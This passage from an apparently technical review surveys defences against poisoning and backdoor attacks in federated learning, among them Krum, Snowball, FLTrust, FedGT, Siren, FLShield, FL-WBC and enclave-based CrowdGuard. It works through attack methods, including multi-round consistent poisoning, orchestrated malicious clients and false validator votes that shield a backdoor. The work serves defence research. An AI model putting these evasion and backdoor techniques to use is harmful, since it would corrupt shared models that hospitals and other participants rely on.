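The simplest server-only defence replaces the mean with the median. Suppose three honest clients want to change a parameter by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and two malicious clients each send 50. The mean is 20.6, but the median is 1.1, only 0.1 more than it would have been without the attackers. As long as fewer than half of the values are malicious, the median stays within the range of the honest ones.

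This gives less protection when that range is wider. If the honest clients have very different data and send 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8, the same two attackers move the median from 1.0 to 1.8. The attackers can do this for every parameter in every round.

Khan and colleagues measured how differences between clients' data affect the trimmed mean. This method, a close relative of the median, discards a set number of the largest and smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. They used Fashion-MNIST and made 20 of 100 clients malicious. Without an attack, accuracy fell only from 88% to 86% as the clients' data became more varied. Under one standard attack, it fell from 80% to 59%. Under a stronger attack, accuracy on the most varied data was 51%.

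Krum compares whole updates instead of single parameters. For each update, the server adds up the distances to its nearest neighbours, and it keeps the update with the smallest total. In an example with seven clients and a one-parameter model, five honest clients send 0.7, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.6, two malicious clients send 5.0 and 5.1, and the server looks at two neighbours for each update. The total for 1.1 is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which is the lowest. The total for 5.0 is 0.1 + 3.4 = 3.5, because it has only one close neighbour. A third malicious client near 5.0 would give it two, and the server could then select it. The server therefore needs a rough estimate of the number of attackers to choose how many neighbours to use, but it has no reliable way to get one.

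Krum also discards what the other clients learned in that round. Multi-Krum discards less by repeating the selection and combining the updates it picks.

Both versions can miss backdoors. Qin, Chen and colleagues explain in *Resisting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Bidirectional Elections and Individual Perspective* that a backdoor typically changes only a small part of the model, so a poisoned update can look much like an honest one. Honest updates also differ from one another because the clients hold different data. When the researchers plotted 50 updates from one round, the poisoned and honest ones were mixed together with no clear boundary.

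### Votes that the server computes itself

In Qin and colleagues' own defence, Snowball, the server selects updates using votes it calculates itself, and clients do not vote. For each update in turn, the server groups all the updates by similarity, starting from that update and the ones furthest from it, then gives a vote to every member of that update's group. It does this separately for each layer of the network and gives more weight to votes from clearly separated groups.

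Suppose six updates to a single parameter are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.1, and the last two are poisoned. The first four vote for themselves and one another, so they get four votes each, while the poisoned ones get two each. If four of the six were poisoned and close together, they would get the most votes instead.

Snowball keeps only the tenth of updates with the most votes, or five out of 50, because a larger group would be more likely to include a poisoned one. Training on so few would waste many honest updates, so the server adds more once the model has begun to converge. It trains a small neural network to reproduce the differences between the five chosen updates. It then adds other updates whose differences from the chosen ones the network also reproduces well, a few at a time, until it has half of the total.

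In the main tests, 20% of clients were malicious and had poisoned 30% of their training data. The table shows attack success rates for a pixel trigger, except on Sentiment140, a language dataset, where the trigger was a short piece of added text. The last column gives the result for a hypothetical defence that removes every poisoned update.

| Dataset | No defence | Krum | Snowball | Perfect removal |
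|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| FEMNIST | 99.7% | 100.0% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Sentiment140 | 93.6% | 75.6% | 14.5% | 9.9% |

Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 74.3% with Snowball and 75.9% without a defence. Part of this drop is built into the method. If 40 of 50 updates are honest and the server keeps 25, it must discard at least 15 honest ones in every round.

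These are strong results for a defence that needs no data on the server and no help from clients. But the tests used two standard backdoor attacks that were not designed to evade Snowball. An attacker that knows how the server counts votes has a reason to keep its update close to the honest ones. The most important question for Snowball is how much of the backdoor would survive that constraint. The server also has to see every individual update, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation.

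### Comparing updates with trusted data

FLTrust compares each client's update with one the server produces itself, rather than with other clients' updates. The server produces its update by training the current model on a small, clean dataset it has collected. It then gives each client a trust score based on how similar the two updates are, and weights the clients by their scores.

A common way to measure similarity is the cosine of the angle between two updates, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose the server's update raises two parameters by 1 each. An honest client's update that raises them by 2 and 1 has a cosine of about 0.95 with the server's. A malicious client's update that lowers both by 1 has a cosine of −1, and the server could give any update with a negative cosine a weight of zero. The server also needs to limit the size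 of each update, because the cosine depends only on direction.

The server supplies the reference, so malicious clients cannot make one another look normal just by agreeing. In principle, the comparison does not require an honest majority, but the model still needs enough honest clients to learn anything useful from them.

The weak point is instead the server's dataset, which has to resemble the clients' data. If it does not, the server will give low scores to honest clients whose data is not represented. Like a strict cap on sample counts, this could reduce the weight given to the only hospital that treats a certain disease. The server cannot distinguish suspicious updates from merely unusual ones, and FLTrust provides no way to ask the hospital which kind it sent. A report from the hospital would not settle the matter if the hospital might be lying.

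### Testing groups of clients

The median, Krum, Snowball and FLTrust all need to inspect individual updates, though cryptographic versions of some of these methods exist. One system lets the server learn the distances between hidden updates so that it can run Multi-Krum. Another, called RFA, uses secure aggregation to approximate a kind of median for whole updates. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach, borrowed from medical testing. A laboratory can save tests by mixing samples from several people, because a negative result clears everybody in the group. FedGT tests clients in groups in the same way, and its server sees only the sum of the updates in each group.

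Overlapping groups can let the server identify individual malicious clients. For example, the server can arrange nine clients in a three-by-three grid and test each row and each column as a group. If only the client in the middle of the top row is malicious, only the top row and the middle column test positive, which identifies that client. If two clients in different rows and columns are malicious, two rows and two columns test positive, leaving four suspects. If three are malicious, one in each row and column, every group tests positive and the server learns nothing about which clients are honest.

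Overlapping groups can also leak information. If the server knew the sum for Anna, Ben and Carol and the sum for Anna and Ben, it could subtract the second from the first to get Carol's update. FedGT therefore chooses its groups using error-correcting codes, which engineers normally use to repair damaged messages. In the main experiments, 15 clients formed eight groups of four, and the server could not isolate fewer than four clients by adding and subtracting the group sums. This gives the same privacy as secure aggregation among four clients, which is less than among all 15 but much better than exposing each update.

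The server still needs a way to test each group. Xhemrishi and colleagues gave it 100 clean images and measured how well each group's combined model did on them. They also reduced part of each model's parameters to a single number that captures the main way the models differ. The server used these two measurements to sort the groups into clusters, treated the best-performing cluster as clean and the rest as contaminated, and worked out which clients most probably caused the pattern. The calculation allowed for some wrong test results.

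In one CIFAR-10 experiment, malicious clients labelled their photographs of horses as deer. With five malicious clients out of 15, the undefended model mistook nearly 40% of horses for deer. RFA reduced this to 25.2%. The two versions of FedGT reduced it to 18.3% and 5.3%, but the more effective version also excluded more honest clients.

False alarms were more of a problem on ISIC2019, a collection of skin-lesion photographs that differed a lot between clients. When attackers labelled melanomas as moles, about a fifth of the group tests gave the wrong answer. FedGT still reduced the attack more than removing exactly the malicious clients would have. The researchers explain that it also excluded some honest clients whose unusual data had been harming the model. Excluding them may have improved the average result, but a hospital with unusual patients may have joined the project so that the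 model would learn about them.

The attacks in these experiments were also fairly easy to detect with clean data, since a model that mistakes horses for deer does badly on ordinary photographs of horses. A backdoor that needs a trigger might not affect accuracy on ordinary photographs, and FedGT would then need a different test.

FedGT makes narrower assumptions about attackers than the voting defences do. It assumes that malicious clients poisoned their data before training began and then follow the rules. Xhemrishi and colleagues consider this the most realistic threat among established institutions such as banks and hospitals. The server ran the group tests only once, in the first or fifth round, so the experiments do not cover clients that can change their behaviour later. Running the tests every round would help, but each round of testing requires about twice as much communication as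 ordinary secure aggregation. The method is also designed for fewer than 50 clients, because the calculation that identifies suspects grows exponentially with the number of tests.

The table lists what each defence needs. It includes the version of BaFFLe in which the server tests the combined model on its own data, without votes from clients.

| Defence | Clean data on the server | What the server must see | Honest clients needed |
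|---|---|---|---|
| Median | None | Every update | More than half |
| Krum | None | Every update | More than half, and an estimate of the number of attackers |
| Snowball | None | Every update | More than half |
| FLTrust | A small set that resembles the clients' data | Every update | No majority in principle |
| FedGT | 100 images in the experiments | The sum for each group | At least 10 of 15 in the main design |
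| BaFFLe, server only | Enough to measure errors for each class | The combined model | No majority for the verdict |

The two defences that work with secure aggregation need test data, while those that need no test data have to see every update. Designers turned to clients for help because some servers have neither test data nor access to individual updates.

### What the server loses without clients' data

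Andreina and colleagues ran BaFFLe's test both with client votes and with the server alone, so the two can be compared directly. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for each, and for the version that combines them, when each tester compared the new model with a history of 20 earlier changes.

| Server's share of all data | False alarms: server alone | False alarms: clients | False alarms: both | Adaptive attacks missed: server alone | Adaptive attacks missed: clients | Adaptive attacks missed: both |
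|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.4% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 33.3% | 11.1% | 0% |
| 5% | 19.3% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 13.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |

The clients did better on both measures. The difference in false alarms is more convincing because it appears in all three rows. The results for adaptive attacks rest on very few cases. With roughly nine poisoned updates per test, the server would have missed six of 27 and the clients one.

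More data did not clearly help the server on CIFAR-10. When it held 10% of the images, about 11 times as many as the average client, it still rejected 11.4% of clean models. On FEMNIST the amount did matter, as the server rejected no clean models when it held 1% of the data but 17.9% of them when it held about 0.1%. The clients rejected none in either case.

Some of the clients' advantage probably comes from there being ten of them. If ten testers each wrongly flag 15% of clean models, and their mistakes are independent, five or more of them will flag the same clean model only about 1% of the time. The clients' actual rate of 2% to 3% is a little higher, as expected if their mistakes overlap. A server with several separate datasets might get part of the same benefit by testing on each and requiring some agreement between the results.

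No client in this experiment lied, so the comparison measures the value of clients' data and of having many testers, not resistance to lying. False votes can raise the false-alarm rate when clients vote, but not when the server tests models alone. If each honest client independently flags 15% of clean models and the quorum is five, two liars in the group of ten would raise the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 11%, roughly the same as the server's. Three liars would raise it to about 28%. On these assumptions, asking the clients is clearly better than relying on the server alone if at most one client lies, and clearly worse if three do.

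### How attackers defeat server-only defences

Making a harmful update pass inspection is harder than sending a false vote, but attackers have become good at it. Some of the mathematical guarantees behind robust averaging are also weaker than they appear. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) point out in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* that these guarantees limit how far an attacker can move the model's parameters, but a small movement can still cause a large increase in errors. The guarantees also rest on assumptions about the clients' data that often do not hold.

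Xie and colleagues noticed that earlier attacks partly cancelled themselves out, because the malicious updates pushed the same parameters up in one round and down in the next. A defence that weakened the attack in every round could therefore look very effective. Their own attack pushes parameters in a consistent direction across rounds, so whatever gets past the defence accumulates. They report that it broke eight defences, including Multi-Krum, FLTrust and FLDetector, and in many cases reduced the model to random guessing. The attacker used only fake clients and did not need to know the server's defence or anything about honest clients' data.

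An attacker that does know the defence can go further. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026), by Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, describes an attack in which malicious clients coordinate through their own server and adjust their updates to the defence in use. The defences tested included Krum, the trimmed mean and MUD-HoG, which looks for suspicious patterns in each client's past updates. With 10% of clients malicious, accuracy under MUD-HoG fell from 91.4% to 67.5% on MNIST and from 69.9% to 10%, no better than guessing, on CIFAR-10. The trimmed mean held up better at lower shares of malicious clients but deteriorated sharply when the share reached 15%. Krum did badly on MNIST even at 5%. Above 30%, none of these defences detected the attack.

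Both papers study attacks meant mainly to ruin the model's accuracy, which an operator would eventually notice. They provide less evidence about whether a hard-to-notice backdoor could get past the same defences. Their percentages of malicious clients are also high for a large phone network that keeps out fake accounts, though not for one that doesn't.

Shaaban and colleagues propose a new server-only detector. It predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and flags clients whose updates are too far from the prediction. They report that detection, together with a method for repairing the model, restored accuracy to over 90% within a few rounds. However, FLDetector works on much the same principle, and Khan and colleagues had already designed an attack that keeps malicious updates close to the server's predictions. FLDetector missed malicious clients in all but one of their test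 settings. In many cases it also removed honest clients, so the attacker caused false alarms without sending any reports. The new detector needs to be tested against this kind of attacker before its results can be relied on.

### Weak tests of defences

The history of defences that look strong until somebody tries harder to break them has a partial explanation in how researchers test them. Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on defences and found the following habits:

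- About 30% relied on MNIST, which is so simple that a model trained on it resists many attacks without any defence.
- About half used clients with similar data, which makes malicious updates easier to spot.
- About 40% used only simple attacks, such as random noise or wrong labels.
- About 40% used a slow training algorithm, which changes how much time the attacker has to do damage.
- Only 24% tested the large networks of devices for which federated learning was first designed.
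- Only 4% reported results for individual clients as well as the overall average.

The researchers then repeated tests of three defences under different conditions. With 20% of clients malicious, the trimmed mean lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on MNIST but about 50% on CIFAR-10. FLDetector found every malicious client on slightly altered versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but none on FEMNIST. FedRecover, which tries to repair a poisoned model by estimating what honest training would have produced, ended 11 points short of the original accuracy on FEMNIST and 19 points short on CIFAR-10. In one test, starting again with the honest clients gave about 80% accuracy, while FedRecover gave 76% with the same number of exact updates from clients.

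Three defences are a small sample, and Khan and colleagues chose them to represent different approaches, not because they were the best available. But the size of the changes is hard to dismiss. A result on MNIST with a simple attack is very little evidence of how the same defence would perform on harder data against an attacker that has studied the defence.

Testing a server-only defence properly means trying the most damaging updates that can pass its inspection. A report-dependent defence needs the same test, but with malicious clients also choosing their reports to suit the attack, because a real attacker would manipulate updates and reports together.

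## Limiting what a false report can do

A server that cannot tell true reports from false ones can still reduce the effect of false ones by using quorums, restricted rankings and caps to limit how much each report counts. It can also respond to a report by running its own check. Some defences need no reports because honest clients repair the model as they train.

### Alarms that the server checks

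*Siren* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2021) lets clients raise an alarm but leaves the final decision to the server. Each client sets aside some of its data for testing and keeps the model it trained in the previous round. When a new global model arrives, the client tests both models. If the global model does not beat its own by a set margin, the client raises an alarm and continues training from its own model.

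The main experiments used a margin of four percentage points. Taken literally, this margin would make an honest client raise an alarm late in training just because its own model had nearly caught up, so false alarms from honest clients could be common.

If nobody raises an alarm, the server averages all the updates. Otherwise it tests the alarming clients' models on a small clean dataset of its own, which held 100 images in the experiments, and treats accuracies within ten points of each other as similar. Suppose two of ten clients raise an alarm:

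- If their models score 88% and 90%, and the best silent client's model scores 89%, the server concludes that the alarm was false. It keeps the global model and drops the two alarming clients' updates.
- If their models score 88% and 90% but the best silent client's scores only 60%, the server concludes that the silent clients are the attackers. It returns to the previous global model and uses only the alarming clients' updates.
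- If their models score 90% and 50%, the server concludes that only the first client is honest. It returns to the previous global model, uses that client's update and ignores all the silent clients.

The server also compares directions, and rejects an update that points more than 90 degrees away from the most accurate one.

A client that raises a simple false alarm therefore loses its place in the round, and the server uses some extra computing time. Guo and colleagues worried that constant attacks would waste a lot of computing time, so the server can also count how often it has judged each client malicious. With ten clients, it stops accepting a client's updates once that client's count passes 4.5. Because this may ban honest clients with unusual data, the server sometimes rechecks banned clients and subtracts 0.5 from a client's count if it looks honest.

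The researchers tested Siren with 40% and 80% malicious clients. On Fashion-MNIST with ten clients, four of which reversed their updates, accuracy was 90.9%, against 91.5% without an attack. With eight malicious clients, accuracy stayed at 84% or higher. On CIFAR-10, where a very simple model reached only 55.3% without an attack, the same attack reduced accuracy to 51.6% with four malicious clients and 45.5% with eight. Siren can work without an honest majority because the server has trusted data it can use to decide between conflicting client reports.

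Relying on that data is also a weakness. Suppose the global model has a backdoor that shows up only on one hospital's unusual patients. The hospital raises an alarm, but every model does about equally well on the server's 100 images, so the server applies the first rule, keeps the backdoored model and treats the hospital as malicious.

The third rule appears to allow a worse attack. Suppose two malicious clients raise an alarm about a clean model. One submits a backdoored update that keeps ordinary accuracy at 90%, and the other submits a useless update with 10% accuracy. Because these accuracies are so different, the server discards the updates of all eight honest clients and uses only the backdoored one. The attack would need only two malicious clients, however many honest ones took part, provided that no honest client raised an alarm.

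Guo and colleagues argue that an attacker would find it hard to disguise both the direction of its update and the accuracy of its model, but they did not test adaptive attackers. They also report no test in which the attack consisted of false alarms. *Siren+*, the successor by Guo, Wang and colleagues, combines alarms with differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide individual data, to protect against both poisoning and attempts to infer clients' data.

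### Validators that judge blended models

*FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) relies on clients' data for validation instead of the server's. The paper describes two problems with earlier validation schemes. Sending one client's model to another can expose the first client's data. Voting on the combined model, as in BaFFLe, could let an attacker poison every round and leave the server with no combined model it can accept.

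As a compromise, they have validating clients judge blends of several updates. In one version, the server makes a blend for each client, taking 25% from that client's update and 75% from the others. Updates similar to the client's own get more weight, and those pointing in the opposite direction get none. Poisoned updates therefore blend mostly with one another. A second version, for larger systems, sorts the updates into clusters and averages each cluster.

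The server picks validating clients at random to measure how much each blend improves the loss on each class of image compared with the previous global model. Suppose a blend improves the loss by 0.10 on cats and 0.08 on dogs but worsens it by 0.30 on cars. The server uses the worst figure, −0.30, as the blend's score, because an average could hide an attack on one class. Using the average instead reduced the model's accuracy on the attacked class from 83.6% to 73.0%.

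Before scoring the blends, the server discards validators' reports that look unlike the rest. It then keeps the best-scoring half of the blends, clips the original updates that went into them, and averages the clipped updates.

Since the server always keeps half of the updates, no combination of false reports can void a round. False reports can only influence which half it keeps. However, the server throws away about half of the updates even when nobody is attacking.

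Discarding unusual reports works only if honest validators agree, which non-IID data would normally prevent. Measuring each class separately helps, because a validator with many photographs of cats and one with few can still get similar averages for cats. In one test, clients belonged to ten groups, each with a different main class. The average distance between two reports was 0.0126 within a group and 0.0128 between groups, but every client had images from all ten classes. A validator with too few images of a class leaves that figure blank, and the server estimates it from the other reports. The figures for a class that few honest clients hold would therefore depend on very few real measurements.

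Kabir and colleagues tested FLShield against two attacks in which malicious validators reported false figures. In one, the validators searched for figures that would both pass the filter and move poisoned blends into the top half. In the other, they changed their true measurements as little as they could. With 40% of clients malicious, FLShield removed every poisoned update in seven of the eight combinations of attack and defence version. In the eighth, it removed 90%, and the backdoor's success rate rose only from 1.7% to 2.5%.

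Without the filter, in a test where attackers labelled cars as trucks, the server caught only 10% of the poisoned updates, and accuracy on cars was 15.7%, compared with 83.4% with the filter.

This is much better evidence than there is for BaFFLe, because the validators lied and knew how the server would treat false reports. Kabir and colleagues also varied the malicious share from 10% to 45% in a separate test of poisoned updates and saw no noticeable drop in performance. But the filter needs an honest majority among the validators, and choosing validators at random does not guarantee one. If 40% of a large population is malicious, a random group of 25 has a malicious majority about 15% of the time.

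FLShield can also miss a weak enough backdoor. When attackers put very few poisoned images into each training batch, their blends reached the top half. Such backdoors barely worked even without a defence, succeeding 3.3% of the time when each batch contained four poisoned images. That result applies to the trigger and training method tested, and a more efficient trigger might need fewer poisoned images.

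### Keeping clients away from their own updates

FLShield draws validators from the clients, so a malicious client may have to judge a blend built on its own update. The server could prevent this by barring clients from judging their own work. This precaution helps most against a lone attacker. If one of 20 clients is malicious and the server picks ten validators for each model, the attacker would judge its own model half the time without the precaution and never with it.

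Barring a client from validating its own model does little against attackers who cooperate. If nine of the 20 clients are malicious, a random group of ten validators contains 4.5 malicious clients on average. Excluding a malicious client that submitted the model reduces this to about 4.2, because the other eight can still vote for it.

Hiding which client submitted each model would make it harder for a hospital to target a rival, but accomplices could still recognise one another's models. They know the backdoor's trigger, so they can add it to a few images, see which model gives the attacker's answer, and vote "clean" on that one.

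A server could go further and use a separate group of validators that never train. An attacker would then have to get clients into both groups, which would be difficult if the validators were a few vetted hospitals, for example. On an open phone network, the attacker could register fake phones in both groups. Separating the groups would also give up BaFFLe's saving in communication.

### Testing validators on known models

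The server could also check validators by mixing in models whose status it already knows, such as one it has poisoned itself. A validator that calls this model clean would lose influence over later votes. Companies that pay people to label images often check the work similarly, by including images with known labels.

These tests should catch a client that always votes "clean", but not one that lies selectively. An attacker protecting its own backdoor can use the trigger to recognise its own model, vote "clean" on that model, and vote honestly on everything else. It would then pass every test and might gain more influence than an honest client.

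Decoys should work better against false alarms. Suppose the server sends each validator the new model and a clean decoy that looks equally new. A lying validator that wants to flag only the new model has to guess which of the two to flag. After five such guesses, the chance that it has never flagged a decoy is 1 in 32.

Making such a decoy is difficult. Clients would recognise an earlier global model because they have already received it. The server could train that model a little further, but it would need suitable data of its own and would have to be sure that the earlier model was clean. If the model contained an unnoticed backdoor, the server would punish the honest validators that found it.

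A wrong answer to a known-answer test does not prove that a validator is dishonest. If the server plants a backdoor that affects green cars, a client with only photographs of dogs will miss it. Reducing that client's influence on votes about cars would make sense, but it might be the only client able to detect a backdoor that affects dogs. The experiments on Siren and FLShield did not use known-answer tests, so they do not show how large these effects would be.

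### Defences that only honest clients run

Another way to avoid false reports is to have clients carry out the defence during training and send nothing extra. Sun, Li and colleagues designed one such defence, *FL-WBC*, to remove poison that has already entered the global model.

They first asked why a poisoned model stays poisoned after the attacker has left. Ordinary training corrects a parameter only if changing it affects the client's loss. For a single parameter and one training step, their analysis reduces to

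$$\delta_{\text{new}} \approx (1-\eta h)\,\delta_{\text{old}}$$

where $\delta$ is the error that the attacker introduced, $\eta$ is the size of the training step, and $h$ is the curvature, which measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the parameter moves. Suppose the attacker shifts two parameters by 1 each and the step size is 0.1. If the first has a curvature of 1, honest training multiplies its error by 0.9 at each step, leaving about 0.12 after 20 steps. If the second has a curvature of zero, its error is still 1. A backdoor can therefore survive in parameters that the ordinary task hardly uses.

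FL-WBC has honest clients disturb those parameters. After each training step, the client draws a random number for every parameter. If the number's size is greater than the change in that parameter's slope since the previous step, the client adds the number, scaled by the step size, to the parameter. In the example, the second parameter would receive noise almost every time, and the first would receive it less often because its slope keeps changing while training corrects it.

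The noise has no preferred direction, so it does not push the second parameter back to its original value. The noise presumably works because the backdoor depends on a fairly precise combination of values, while the ordinary task can tolerate changes to parameters it barely uses.

A malicious client gains little by not adding noise. It would have sent a poisoned update anyway, and honest clients can still add noise in the same round or later ones. The server doesn't need clients to report whether they added noise, so they can't mislead it with false reports. An attacker could move the backdoor into parameters with higher curvature, where clients add less noise, but ordinary training can correct it more easily there.

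In Sun and colleagues' experiments, an attack took place in one round in ten on average, and five of the ten clients in that round were malicious. The attackers tried to make the model mislabel one chosen image. FL-WBC brought the model's confidence in the wrong label below 50% within one round when clients had similar data and within five when they did not. It reduced ordinary accuracy by less than five percentage points. With the median or trimmed mean instead, the attack still worked ten rounds later.

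The researchers argue that random noise makes effective adaptive attacks impossible, which is more than their experiments show. The main remaining weakness is that the noise takes time to remove a backdoor. Their attackers appeared about once every ten rounds, so the model usually had several rounds without them to recover. If 10% of clients were malicious and ten clients were picked at random each round, at least one malicious client would take part in 65% of rounds and could restore the backdoor before the noise had removed it.

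In *FLIP*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues tested a different client-side defence against attackers who took part in every round. Each honest client searches for a small pattern that, when added to its clean images, makes the global model misclassify them. The client then trains on some images with the pattern added and their correct labels kept, which teaches the model to ignore the pattern. The table gives attack success rates, with accuracy on clean images in brackets.

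| Dataset | No defence | Krum | FLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% (98.7%) | 0.1% (97.6%) | 1.9% (96.6%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100.0% (80.4%) | 20.0% (73.2%) | 17.7% (73.0%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.7% (77.8%) | 18.8% (40.3%) | 22.9% (71.3%) |

Krum did better than FLIP on MNIST and about as well on Fashion-MNIST, so Zhang and colleagues' results do not quite support their conclusion that existing defences all fail under this attack. FLIP's advantage is clearer on CIFAR-10, where Krum ruined ordinary accuracy and the attack still succeeded at least 63% of the time against the other seven defences they compared.

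FLIP works only if the pattern that honest clients find is close enough to the real trigger. The researchers tested fixed patches and left more varied triggers, such as reflections, to future work. The method also relies partly on refusing to classify images when the model's confidence is low, so some ordinary images may go unclassified.

Both defences still send the repaired updates through the shared average, where malicious updates can work against them. *Client-Side Patching against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Molina-Coronado, 2024) avoids this by having each client repair its own copy of the final model. Clients search for possible triggers during training. At the end, each client trains its copy on correctly labelled images that contain those triggers, and does not share the result. A malicious client that skips this step leaves only its own copy unprotected.

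When 40% of clients were malicious and the data was non-IID, patching reduced the success rate of model replacement from 99.1% to 6.4% on MNIST and from 98.4% to 0.4% on Fashion-MNIST. Accuracy on MNIST fell from 97.8% to 95.4%. These are easy datasets, and each client must find the triggers using only its own data. Private patches also do not help anyone who receives the shared model without taking part in training, such as a hospital that buys it later.

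Some ways of adding privacy noise are much more vulnerable than others to clients that skip their part. Suppose ten clients use secure aggregation and each adds a small amount of noise, so that only the total is large enough to hide individual data. If four clients add none, the standard deviation of the total noise falls by 23%. This weakens the protection for everyone's data, including that of the six honest clients, and the server cannot see who left out the noise. The honest clients could compensate by adding more, but they would need to assume in advance how many others might cheat, and the model would be less accurate if nobody did. If each client instead adds enough noise to protect its own data, a client that skips the step exposes only its own data.

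### The cost of a false alarm

When a defence collects flags from clients, the damage from false ones depends on how the server responds to them. Suppose it discards a round's model whenever at least three of ten randomly chosen validators flag it. If 20% of all clients are malicious, they can force the server to discard about 32% of rounds, even if honest clients never flag a good model by mistake. Training then takes about 1.5 times as long, because only 68% of rounds count.

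Honest mistakes make this worse. If each honest client also flags 5% of clean models by chance, the server loses about 44% of rounds and training takes 1.8 times as long.

When clients flag a model, a server with clean data could run its own test and discard the model only if it fails that test. The table compares both policies for a project that would take 38 days without an attack, like the Japanese keyboard model. It assumes that honest clients never flag a clean model and that the server's test wrongly rejects 15% of clean models, roughly the rate for BaFFLe's server-only version on CIFAR-10.

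| Malicious share of all clients | Rounds with at least three false flags | Training time if flags void the round | Training time if the server must confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 41 days | 38 days |
| 20% | 32% | 56 days | 40 days |
| 30% | 62% | 99 days | 42 days |
| 40% | 83% | 227 days | 43 days |

Having the server confirm alarms limits the harm that false ones can do, but it also lets the server reject true ones. BaFFLe's server missed more adaptive attacks than its clients did, so a server that must confirm every alarm will accept some poisoned models that the clients caught.

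When validators judge clients separately, the server can instead reduce the weight of a flagged client. If ten clients have equal weight and the server cuts one client's weight to a fifth, that client's share of the average falls from 10% to about 2%, and the other nine continue as before. No round is lost, but an operator is less likely to notice a false report, because a project that learns little from one honest hospital may look healthy, while one that keeps discarding models has an obvious problem.

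A malicious client also keeps some influence when its weight is reduced. In the same example, an attacker that expects the reduction can multiply its update by 46 instead of 10 to replace the model. The server therefore also needs to clip updates, though a patient attacker can still poison the model a little in each round.

A server without clean data could ask a second random group of ten clients before discarding a model. If 20% of clients are malicious, both groups would contain at least three liars in only about 10% of rounds. However, the second vote also makes a poisoned model more likely to survive. If the liars vote "clean" on it and half of the honest clients notice the backdoor, a single group misses about 17% of poisoned models, and requiring both groups to agree to discard a model raises this to 31%.

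## Checking that a report was honestly computed

Limiting the effect of false reports does not help the server recognise them, but cryptography and protected hardware can give it evidence of how a client produced its report. There are three separate things such evidence might show:

1. The client ran the program that the server prescribed.
2. The program used the data to which the client had committed itself.
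3. Those data are genuine, meaning that they fairly represent what the client holds.

A commitment is a short code that the client calculates from its dataset and publishes. The code reveals practically nothing about the data, but changing a single photograph would change the code, so the client cannot later swap datasets without detection.

### A correct test on chosen data

Suppose a client should vote "poisoned" if a model mislabels more than 5% of the client's photographs of cars. The model has the backdoor that makes it label green cars as birds. A malicious client has 200 photographs of cars, including 20 of green cars. The model mislabels those 20 and four others, which is 12% of the total, so an honest test would produce a "poisoned" vote.

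The client instead deletes the green cars, commits to the other 180 photographs and runs the test exactly as instructed. The model mislabels four of them, or 2.2%, and the client votes "clean". A perfect proof would confirm that the client ran the right program on the committed data, yet the vote would still help the backdoor. Inspecting the photographs would not catch this either, because each one is real and correctly labelled.

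The same method works for rankings. A client that adds the trigger to its own images will correctly find the backdoor neurons active and rank them as worth keeping.

Making clients commit to their test photographs before they see the new model prevents some of these lies. Suppose a clean new model correctly classifies 40 photographs that the previous model got wrong, and misclassifies 30 that the previous model got right. A client that has seen both models can discard the 40 to make the new model look worse. A client that must commit first doesn't know which photographs to discard. But committing first doesn't stop an attacker from hiding its own backdoor, because the attacker already knows to leave out green cars.

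### Protected hardware

A trusted execution environment runs a program in an area of memory called an enclave. The processor isolates this area and typically encrypts it, so even the computer's operating system cannot read it. Intel, AMD, ARM and Nvidia make versions of this technology.

Remote attestation lets another computer check which program is in the enclave before sending it anything confidential. In outline, it works as follows:

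1. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the program as it loads.
2. It signs the fingerprint, together with a fresh random number from the other computer, using a key that traces back to a secret built into the chip. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old signature.
3. The other computer checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it expected.
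4. If both match, the two computers open an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

In CrowdGuard, clients vote on one another's models, and both the server and the clients use enclaves. Each client starts an enclave and loads its dataset into it. The server checks the clients' enclaves, and the clients check the server's, because a fake server could send requests designed to extract information about their data. After training, each client sends its encrypted model to the server's enclave, which passes the models to the clients' enclaves for testing. The server's enclave then combines the votes and averages the models that pass.

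CrowdGuard's enclaves keep the models confidential, but Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee honest votes, because a malicious client can give its enclave manipulated data. The client can also tamper with its own model, which the test uses as a reference. CrowdGuard therefore still needs an honest majority and its method of grouping votes.

The enclave does make lying harder, because the client must find inputs that produce the vote it wants. Clients could also train inside the enclave, which CrowdGuard allows but does not require. Doing so could stop a client from multiplying its update by ten, but not from training on green cars labelled as birds.

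### What depends on the hardware

Rieger and colleagues assume that the protected hardware works as intended. They exclude attacks that extract the keys built into it, as well as side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing. They note that side-channel attacks have extracted data from enclaves, and cite work on countermeasures.

This assumption is riskier for clients than for a well-guarded data centre, because a malicious client may own the processor and can experiment on it for as long as it likes. If it extracted the signing key, it could produce a valid attestation for a program it never ran. This would give it little more influence over CrowdGuard's vote, since it could already supply false data. The greater harm would be to privacy, because it could read the other clients' models and try to infer their training data. An operator who broke into the server's enclave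 could also read the models, and could ignore the votes.

Testing 20 models took an average of 29.5 seconds inside an Intel enclave, compared with 18.1 seconds on the same kind of processor without protection and 12.8 seconds with a graphics card. Attestation took 0.1 seconds. Most of the extra time came from running photographs through the models, which took 19.7 seconds in the enclave and 10.5 outside it.

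That is a modest cost for a hospital, but phones are harder to equip. Although many contain ARM's version of the hardware, Rieger and colleagues point out that only vendors can install programs in it.

### Testing on data that nobody can read

In *SLVR*, clients supply validation data in a form that nobody can read, and a separate group of computers runs the test. Clients therefore don't report test results, and they don't each need protected hardware.

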